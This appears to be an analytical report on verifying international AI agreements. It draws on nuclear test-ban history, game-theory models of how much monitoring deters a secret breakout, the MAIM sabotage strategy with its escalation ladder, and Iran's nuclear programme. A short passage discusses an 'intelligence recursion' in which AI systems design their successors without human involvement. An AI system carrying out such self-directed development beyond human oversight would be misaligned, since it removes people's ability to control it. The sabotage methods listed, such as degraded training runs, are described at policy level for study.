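| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one site if there were ten secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious events, so their real chances were better than this. But no seismologist could say whether 27% or 53% was high enough, because that depended on how much a few secret tests would matter and how much the Soviet Union feared being caught.

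Each government also had reasons that had little to do with seismology. Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In his memoirs he admitted he had also worried that inspectors would discover how weak the Soviet Union was. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff believed the country needed to keep testing to stay ahead, so more inspections would not have removed their main objection. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted some risk of cheating because he thought a world without a treaty was more dangerous.

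Ten private meetings in January 1963 ended without agreement, and in July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) concludes from this history that governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want an agreement and think workable checks will not cost too much, and that players who don't want one make the real technical difficulties worse. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later test-ban talks, argues that American opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring to delay it.

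Technical facts still set limits. Daley points out that muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity was a real method of evasion. Opponents of a ban assumed that it would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it was to dig the cavity and hide the work. Governments can also change the standard even when the instruments stay the same. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration replaced the 1970s requirement of "adequate" verification with the stricter "effective" verification, which put more emphasis on on-site inspection.

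### Access that reassures also exposes

Khrushchev's fear of revealing weakness is an example of a more general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom limit their weapons, even when both sides would save money by doing so, because inspectors who can see everything would also learn things that would help the other side in a war. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

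In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. If we leave out the discount for future payoffs, the watched state has no reason to cheat when:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance, G is what the cheater gains by having the weapon rather than being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because the reward ends if the other side detects the effort or if the effort succeeds and becomes known.

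With the invented values S = 2, G = 6 and k = 0.1, a 17% chance of detection is enough to deter a secret effort that has a 10% chance of success in each period. If the chance of success rises to 30%, the required chance of detection rises to 79%. Coe and Vaynman note that this is why a state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer watching. AI that speeds up a weapons programme would also raise the required chance of detection, even if the programme's goal stayed the same.

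Monitoring needs a minimum level of access to deter cheating. There is also a maximum, above which the other side would learn so much about the watched state that it might prefer to attack or build up its own forces. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If exposure carried no danger, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however fast one side could arm, because the two sides could increase monitoring until cheating was certain to be detected.

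Coe and Vaynman test this on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They didn't limit air and land forces, because that would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would find its stocks of war material dangerously low. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled his personal security, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding something.

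Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics less weight than Gallagher does. They argue that hawks can block agreements only because each side refuses the access that would satisfy the other's hawks. The test-ban talks support both accounts. Khrushchev's memoirs are consistent with a fear of what inspections would expose, but the American military chiefs wanted to keep testing regardless of how much inspectors could see. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role and argues that the uncertainty that follows social unrest or a change of leader can make agreements possible. Some states then settle for light monitoring, while others, which had expected to be deceived, take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

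For AI, the severity of the problem depends on what else inspectors would see at a site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium with a ban on turning them into weapons. Production is slow and needs a few large plants, whereas weapons work is small and quick and could take place on many military bases. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran accordingly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. A commercial data centre is more like a centrifuge plant, though its owner has trade secrets to protect. A laboratory that uses a model to design weapons is more like a military base, so inspectors would be least welcome there, even though such laboratories matter most for AI-enabled weapons programmes.

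### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argued in August 2026 that AI makes this problem worse. Daley's example is an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of compute. To check declarations, each side would receive records of how the other uses its chips. AI tools that can find a hidden training run in these records can also find other information. A series of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the records and analyse them again years later with better tools.

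Better monitoring can leave less room for agreement because of a loop that Daley describes. A government that fears what its records reveal hands over less, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. Better analysis recovers some of that certainty but makes the remaining records more revealing, so the government assumes the worst and restricts them further. Opponents at home use the uncertainty to demand a stricter standard, and meeting it requires more access.

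The history of satellites is evidence against the general form of the claim. Talks on freezing the numbers of strategic weapons failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellite surveillance, which let each side count the other's missile silos without entering the country. Their explanation is compatible with Daley's argument, which is about information that a state has to hand over, because satellites did not depend on the other side's records.

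Even for records, the effect could go either way. Suppose inspectors need 30% of a data centre's records to be confident, and the host can safely share 50%. Better analysis might reduce the inspectors' need to 20%. If it also reduced the safe share to 15%, agreement would be impossible, but if the safe share fell only to 45%, there would be more room for agreement than before. Daley does not measure either effect. A rival can also apply the same tools to satellite images, job advertisements and customs data without any agreement, so some of the secrets a host hopes to protect may already be lost. The loop is a plausible danger that negotiators should test for, but Daley has not shown that it will usually occur.

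Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means the monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else. The host should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Before deployment, experts would test how much information leaks when inspectors ask many questions or combine the answers with other data.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is an encouraging precedent. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own most sensitive plants. Negotiators later limited continuous monitoring to one factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, in Votkinsk, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was a banned type without learning the technical details of permitted ones. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union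 could still hide some violations.

A filter of this kind is easier to build for missiles, because banned and permitted types differ physically. A banned training run may differ from a permitted one only in its number of operations, so a filter has to process secret data to tell the two apart. Hardware that could do this securely does not yet exist at scale, and Daley describes its reliability against a hostile state as conjecture. A filter for weapons work would be even harder to build, because it would have to determine the purpose of a calculation. A neutral agency could do the filtering instead, but Iraq's experience shows why a host country might not trust one.

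Daley also proposes that experts from both sides jointly test methods of cheating before negotiating positions harden. They would agree on assumptions in advance, disclose their funding and have the results independently replicated. Scientists did something similar for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades. Work on AI would need much shorter cycles, and Daley suggests starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

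### How much monitoring deters a secret advance

American officials have traditionally judged verification by the Baker-Nitze test, as New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* explains. The test requires monitors to detect militarily significant violations in time for an appropriate response, but it does not require certainty. A method that finds a banned training run only after somebody has copied the model would fail this test.

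In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turns this idea into a calculation. Two countries agree to stop making their AI models more capable while continuing safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader, and either could secretly break the agreement. The response window is the time from the start of a violation to the point at which acting no longer helps.

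Each country can either pause or advance by developing more capable models, which gives four possible outcomes. Gan values a country's survival at 1 and control over the future at a further 4, which the two countries share equally unless one advances and the other does not respond. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

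| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| T: it breaks out and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C: both countries restrain themselves | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| R: both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: it waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each would do best by advancing while the other holds back. Without monitoring, each therefore advances no matter what it expects the other to do, and they end up racing.

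Now suppose that monitoring produces a finding against a cheater at an average rate of m per month, at random times. The chance that no finding arrives during a response window of w months is e^(−mw). If a finding arrives in time, the rival resumes development and the cheater gets R. If not, the cheater gets T. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when:

C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × R + e^(−mw) × T

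Subtracting R from both sides and dividing by T − R gives:

e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R) ÷ (T − R)

Taking logarithms then gives the amount of monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)]

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with restraint. Halving the response window doubles the monitoring needed. With Gan's payoffs and a window of 12 months:

ξ = ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.383

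m ≥ 0.383 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.032 findings a month

At that rate a finding takes 31 months on average, and the chance of one within the 12-month window is 32%. That is just enough to deter because the cheater has a lot to lose. With a 32% chance of being caught and getting 1.0, and a 68% chance of getting 3.2, cheating has an expected value of 2.5, the same as restraint.

The countries also have to be willing to pay. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each country, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 that it gains from restraint compared with a race. The most monitoring they will accept is therefore 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056 findings a month. That amount deters only if the window is at least:

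0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

If the window is shorter, monitoring could still deter, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, and the follower has to make the rest of its progress through its own research.

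During the pause, both countries keep adding chips to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root. After two years, a country that decided to cheat would have 16 times as much computing power and could do its own research four times as fast. The gap between the two countries' models would be the same as when the pause began, but the follower could close it in less than half the time it would have needed then.

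| Months into the pause | Follower's time to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff from restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race yields 1.0, so restraint is no longer worthwhile at month 24. The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, about halfway through the 36-month pause that Gan considers. After that, cooperation is no longer supportable, meaning that no amount of monitoring both deters cheating and costs less than the countries gain from it. Comparing the two countries' best models would give no warning of this, because neither model has changed.

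The date when cooperation stops being supportable is sensitive to the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would be supportable until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. Cooperation would be supportable only until month 10.9 if either a country needed two months to restart its own programme after a finding or computing power doubled every three months. The countries can gain time by committing to equal, verified safety research, which makes restraint safer and so more valuable. In Gan's illustration, this extends cooperation to month 25.5.

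### Rivals that are nearly equal

The example assumes a weak follower that depends heavily on diffusion, because its own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. A follower with more chips would not have to slow down as much near the end. If it were still six months behind but its own research were as fast as about 7% of the leader's computing power would allow, cooperation would end at month 8.0. At about 18%, cooperation would end at month 2.5.

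At the start of the pause, a follower with the same computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the two countries would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, because the shortest workable window would fall to 3.45 months.

If the countries are equal in capability too, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. The response window then depends on how big a lead has to be before it is decisive. Suppose that it takes as much progress as a full-speed programme would make in its first 12 months. With Gan's growth rates, a programme that starts d months into the pause makes that much progress in:

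w = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months

This gives a window of 12 months at the start, 7.0 months after one year and 3.9 months after two. Cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4. If the progress of the first six months were decisive, the window would be six months at the start, already too short to sustain cooperation.

The main example only partly fits the United States and China. The follower's lag is close to published estimates for Chinese models, but its research strength is probably not realistic for China. A country that makes its own advanced chips and has several leading AI companies is unlikely to get four-fifths of its progress from diffusion. Month 18.9 is therefore better read as a generous case than as a forecast, unless monitoring is much cheaper than Gan assumes.

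### What a 32% chance leaves out

Gan describes the payoffs and monitoring cost as illustrative, and the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The useful results are the direction of each effect and the formula, which a government could use with its own estimates.

Deterrence in this sense is also weaker than security. At the threshold, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. A government might want to limit that to 10%, for example because the rival's leaders could misjudge the odds or value victory more than expected. It would need:

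m ≥ ln(1 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.19 findings a month

This is six times the monitoring needed for deterrence. In the example, it would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the country gains from restraint. The most monitoring the countries would pay for gives a 49% chance of detection in time at the start of the pause. Monitoring costs would have to fall by about 71% for an agreement to be both affordable and 90% reliable.

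The calculation also assumes that a country that receives a finding acts on it. In the baseline, acting is rational because a race is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. But if governments believed that a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in the AI scenario behind Gan's model, the leader would rather wait than race. The threat to resume would become credible only after about six months of the pause, when safety research had made a race less dangerous.

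The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington has typically been slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In a simple extension of Gan's example, a cheater is deterred at the start of the pause only if the chance of a timely finding that leads to action is at least 32%. Since the two countries would pay for at most a 49% chance of detection, they would have to act on about two-thirds of findings. If a rival expected Washington to ignore half of them, no affordable amount of monitoring would deter it.

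In the model, all findings are true and public, but real monitors would also raise false alarms. A government that had to check each alarm would respond more slowly and might become reluctant to respond at all. In the model, being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final capability level first after the pause ends. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, as it might be if the follower could use it to disable the leader's computers.

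In Gan's model, monitoring uses up money and staff but reveals no secrets. Coe and Vaynman assume that the budget for inspections is usually negligible and that exposure of secrets is what prevents agreements. One rough way to combine the two is to add the harm from exposure to the cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs 27, and the agreement fails from the start if the cost exceeds 47. Harm from exposure would therefore rule out the agreement if it exceeded 20, about three-quarters of the cost of the inspections themselves. The harm could easily be greater than that at sites that hold military secrets.

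### Breakout time as a design target

Negotiators used a similar measure, breakout time, to design the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. It meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon would take longer. Before the agreement, American officials estimated breakout time at two to three months. The agreement aimed to keep it at a year or more for about a decade by limiting Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. After the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran exceeded the limits, official estimates fell to a week or two.

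A year was supposed to leave time to confirm a violation, try diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, consider force. It was also far longer than the IAEA's one-month detection goal for highly enriched uranium. A monthly check with a 90% chance of success would correspond to a rate of about 2.3 findings a month, roughly 70 times the rate that deters violations in Gan's example. Inspectors can aim for such a high rate because they know where the declared material is. They have no comparable detection rate for a secret plant, which is the better comparison for a hidden training run.

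For an AI agreement, the most useful difference between the Iran deal and Gan's pause is what each one limits. The Iran deal restricted the machines and material that a breakout would use, so its breakout time could stay roughly constant. Gan's pause stops research but allows the number of chips to grow, so the window shrinks every month. A limit on new chips would stop the shrinkage caused by chip growth, but it would also restrict ordinary AI services, and a leak of better training methods from outside the agreement could still shorten the window.

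If governments will not limit chips, they can shorten the time allowed for detection instead. A country has to detect a violation and respond before its rival catches up:

time to detect + time to respond < response window

If confirming a finding and restarting development takes three months, inspectors in Gan's example would have nine months to detect a violation that began on the first day of the pause, but only 4.1 months for one that began at month 18. A fixed annual inspection would be too slow even at the start. An agreement could require faster detection each year, or schedule an earlier end to the pause. Gan notes that Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also stresses quick detection and rules that negotiators can update as technology changes.

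These calculations are about who has the most capable model. For a particular weapon, the window depends on the slowest remaining step, so limits on centrifuges would still delay a nuclear programme that used AI for design. A biological programme has no comparable stock or machine to limit, so negotiators could set a target for its breakout time but would have no reliable way to maintain it.

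## Sabotage and attack as responses to a crossed threshold

A finding that arrives within the response window is useful only if a government can act on it. The government can use force to stop a programme, or threaten force to try to keep it from crossing the threshold. Israel and the United States have done both to Iran, and some American strategists expect states to treat AI projects the same way.

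### What a threat needs

Deterrence by denial convinces a rival that its effort will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that the penalties will outweigh the benefits. A threat to destroy an enrichment plant or a data centre works mainly by denial, and a threat of sanctions works by punishment.

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of a book by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, gives three requirements for either kind of threat. The state must be able to carry it out. There must be some chance that it will, though a small chance may be enough if the harm would be great. The rival must also believe that it will be safe if it complies, a condition scholars often leave unstated. If the threat is tied to a monitored threshold, both sides must also know where the threshold is, and the state making the threat must be able to see its rival cross it.

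President Obama's warning to Syria met only some of these conditions. In August 2012 he called the use of chemical weapons a red line. A year later sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. The line was clear and the violation was visible, but the United States did not attack. The threat still had some effect, because Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up the stockpile it declared.

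### When being close to a bomb helps

A state can also use its closeness to a threshold as a threat. Latency is the ability to build a weapon quickly without having built one. According to the Oslo peace research institute PRIO's review of Fuhrmann's book, thirteen countries reached partial nuclear latency, ten reached full latency and another ten built weapons.

Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, describes three ways a state can use nuclear latency. It can threaten to acquire the bomb, as Spain did in 1973 when it showed Henry Kissinger a study of how quickly it could build one. It can threaten to respond to an attack by building a bomb and then retaliating. Or it can come so close to having a bomb that nobody is sure whether it already does. In the early 1990s the CIA put the odds that North Korea had one or two weapons at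 50-50, which may have made some American officials more cautious about attacking.

Fuhrmann used 20 case studies and statistical models to test when this works. States did best if they had plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium but had not decided to build a weapon. They had fewer crises, their rivals were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, and their foreign policies moved closer to those of their rivals. States that had such plants and a dedicated weapons programme got less reliable protection and ran a higher risk of preventive attack (one meant to stop a danger before it develops).

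In Fuhrmann's summary of a recent book, Tristan Volpe argues that a state too close to a bomb loses influence because it can no longer convince others that it will stop. Fuhrmann thinks that being closer generally helps deterrence but agrees that reassurance is essential. An earlier statistical study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, found instead that nuclear latency invites coercion without producing deterrence. The results may differ because Fuhrmann separates restrained programmes from unrestrained ones, and averaging over both could hide the deterrent benefit.

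Former Iranian president Rafsanjani said in 2005 that mastering the fuel cycle would make an attack on Iran foolhardy. In an April 2025 article, Fuhrmann judged that Iran had the technology for this strategy but lacked the reputation it required, because some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build a bomb. Israel attacked Iran two months later.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

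In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applied a similar argument about prevention to AI. It argued that no major power would let a rival reach superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the superintelligence and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

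"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a situation in which a state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects to lose the project to sabotage or attack by rivals. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which a state holds back because its victim could retaliate. The paper argues that MAIM already exists, because data centres are easy to find and hard to protect.

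The strategy includes an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that rivals should discuss in advance so that nobody misreads an attack. The last column of the table below adds what the target would probably notice.

| Step | Examples | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and offices | Often nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Degraded training runs, chips that fail more often | Faults that look ordinary |
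| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on a data centre or its power plant | An attack, perhaps without a clear culprit |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or power plants | An attack and probably the attacker |
| Wider hostilities | Strikes on many data centres, threats to other assets | Open conflict |

Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build large data centres far from cities and to agree not to fortify them. They compare such an agreement to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences to keep both superpowers vulnerable. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and could raise its cost to several hundred billion dollars.

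If a rival could inspect a data centre, it would not have to rely on spies to decide whether to attack, and it could spare sites that only serve consumers. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand such inspections, which AI systems might eventually carry out. They see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time.

A threat against data centres would not deter terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on nonproliferation, which means keeping the tools out of terrorists' hands. States would track AI chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect the weights of their most capable models, and AI companies would detect and refuse malicious requests. Nonproliferation is much closer to existing weapons controls than sabotage is. It is also more relevant to a small group that wants help with a biological weapon, unless the group uses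 an open-weight model.

### Lines that nobody can see

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that mutual assured destruction depends on a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and that AI development has no equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the equivalent is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design the next generation without human involvement. They add that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat.

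The comparison with cyberattacks is less useful than it seems, because a vague line is easier to enforce when the event is obvious. Everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, but a company could move from AI-assisted to fully autonomous research without any change outside its buildings.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) discusses at length the difficulty of detecting when a threshold has been crossed. It argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Research is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. A government might wrongly treat chip purchases for a national cloud service as evidence of an attempt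 to build superintelligence, or miss a real attempt that used few chips.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they say any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, though it doesn't help a government decide whether to strike. In the earlier example of a search among 50,000 buildings, one good detection method produced about 500 false leads, which inspectors could check but no government could bomb.

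The speed of a recursion also limits where states can draw the line. David Abecassis argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that under most projections it would take months to years, and that greater transparency would let states agree on an earlier line. An earlier line would give rivals more time to respond, but it would also cover more ordinary research.

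### How much a lost data centre costs

Sabotage is also a weaker form of denial than it first appears, because a developer can keep copies of a half-trained model elsewhere. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations uses 100,000 H100s at 40% of their maximum speed:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or 29 days

Suppose an attack destroys the site on day 20, but the developer has a copy of the model from day 19 and access to 50,000 chips in another building. The remaining ten days of work would take about 20 days there, so the attack would delay the model by about 11 days. With only 10,000 spare chips, the delay would be about three months. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a state could instead block the supply of advanced chips for months or years, which would do more lasting damage than the loss of a building.

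*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better chips and algorithms would probably make any such regime temporary. As the compute needed for a dangerous model fell, a state would have to find and disable more sites, and smaller ones.

In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a more basic problem. They ask why the threat of sabotage would make a state halt its AI development, since it would lose the programme whether it stopped or a rival destroyed it.

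A simple calculation shows when the objection holds. Let V be the value of the AI industry that a state keeps if it stays below the line, and B the extra value of dominance. An attempt at dominance costs c, and the rival has a chance d of stopping it and destroying the industry too. The rival might also attack a state that has complied, with probability f. Restraint is at least as good as an attempt when:

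(1 − f) × V ≥ (1 − d) × (V + B) − c

The table uses invented values, with V = 1 and c = 0.1.

| Situation | Chance of success that sabotage needs in order to deter |
|---|---|
| Dominance adds as much as the industry is worth (B = 1) | 45% |
| The same, but 30% of compliant states suffer an attack | 60% |
| Dominance adds nine times as much (B = 9) | 89% |
| The same, but 30% of compliant states suffer an attack | 92% |
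| B = 9, and complying means giving up AI entirely | 99% |

The RAND objection is strongest in the last row. It is much weaker if a state can stay below the threshold and keep a profitable AI industry, so the strategy depends on a threshold that exempts ordinary services. But if leaders believe that superintelligence would bring dominance, as MAIM assumes, sabotage would have to succeed about nine times in ten. Mistaken attacks raise the required success rate further because they make compliance less safe.

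Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. Sabotage would slow the state down and force it to spend money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to delay a state, but a state that races anyway has not been deterred.

### Anonymous attacks and early ones

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that a victim could identify who had sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of failure deters a state no matter who would cause the failure. They are right when the aim is only to deny a rival success. However, they also want states to use early, limited attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line, which won't work if the rival mistakes an attack for a software fault. *Superintelligence Strategy*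 recommends some forms of sabotage because training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them. A state would have to choose between hiding an attack and using it to send a message.

The most dangerous objection concerns timing. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack as soon as it gets close to superintelligence, and so attacks first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this with a nuclear standoff, where a first strike pays only if the gain from it exceeds:

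V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the attacker's loss from carrying out the strike. With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with a 90% chance of disarming the rival is worthwhile if the gain is above about 12. If the chance is 10%, the gain has to exceed 910. Secure nuclear arsenals therefore make a first strike unattractive. In the paper's model of an AI race, this protection disappears because the winner dominates in every field, which leaves the loser without a second strike.

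The assumption applies only after one side has won. Until then, the United States and China could each respond to an attack on their data centres with nuclear weapons. Physical strikes between them are therefore much riskier than MAIM's escalation ladder implies, and covert sabotage is the more believable threat.

*Against racing to AGI* weighs the risks of deterrence against those of an unrestrained race. Deterrence could lead to nuclear escalation, particularly if someone in the chain of command misunderstands an order or signal. But an unrestrained race also makes escalation more likely, and deterrence would at least give researchers more time to make AI safe. More recently, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws on research into war as a commitment problem, in which a state may fight now because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. The paper also cites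 the literature on costly signals, which suggests that the rival can partly solve this problem by making sacrifices it would not make if it meant to break its promise.

### Iran from June 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear development by force, so Iran is the closest available test of the theory.

Iran had reduced monitoring before the bombing began. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the surveillance equipment installed under the 2015 agreement. The IAEA (2025) says it can never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made afterwards. Inspectors still visited declared nuclear sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

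On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. The same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and no inspector has ever seen the plant.

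The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. In significant quantities, the agency's unit for material that could make one explosive device, this comes to:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced uranium at this level, and Iran was close to a weapon. Yet the agency had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026).

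Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran agreed to resume inspections, but it cancelled the deal on 20 November, when the IAEA's board passed another resolution on the country.

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. The day after the second round, the IAEA reported regular, unexplained activity at bombed enrichment sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but the two sides were still exchanging strikes in September.

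On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely, because Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any measure. On 13 November the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

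### Delay, and the loss of the means to measure it

Supporters of the attacks can point out that all three enrichment plants known to be operating in June 2025 were destroyed or badly damaged. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that about 15,000 centrifuges at Natanz had probably stopped working, and expected Iran to need entirely new plants. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (The Straits Times, 2026).

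Estimates of the delay vary. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military intervention, cites a preliminary US intelligence assessment from June 2025 that put the delay at only a few months. Much of the enriched uranium may also have survived. In March 2026 Grossi said a little over 200 kg of it had been in tunnels at Isfahan and was probably still there. That is nearly five significant quantities, and it is already enriched most of the way to weapons grade. European Leadership Network's *Significant achievements, yet Iran's nuclear challenge remains unresolved* argues that force can disrupt a programme but cannot erase what its scientists know.

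Critics of the attacks emphasise that since June 2025 inspectors have been unable to account for the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or for another 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium. Before then, they could say how much highly enriched uranium Iran had declared and where it was. Satellites can show that a ruined plant is still in ruins, but they can't measure uranium in a tunnel or rule out a small plant elsewhere. The attacks may well have delayed Iran's programme by years, but they also led to the loss of the inspections that could have confirmed the delay.

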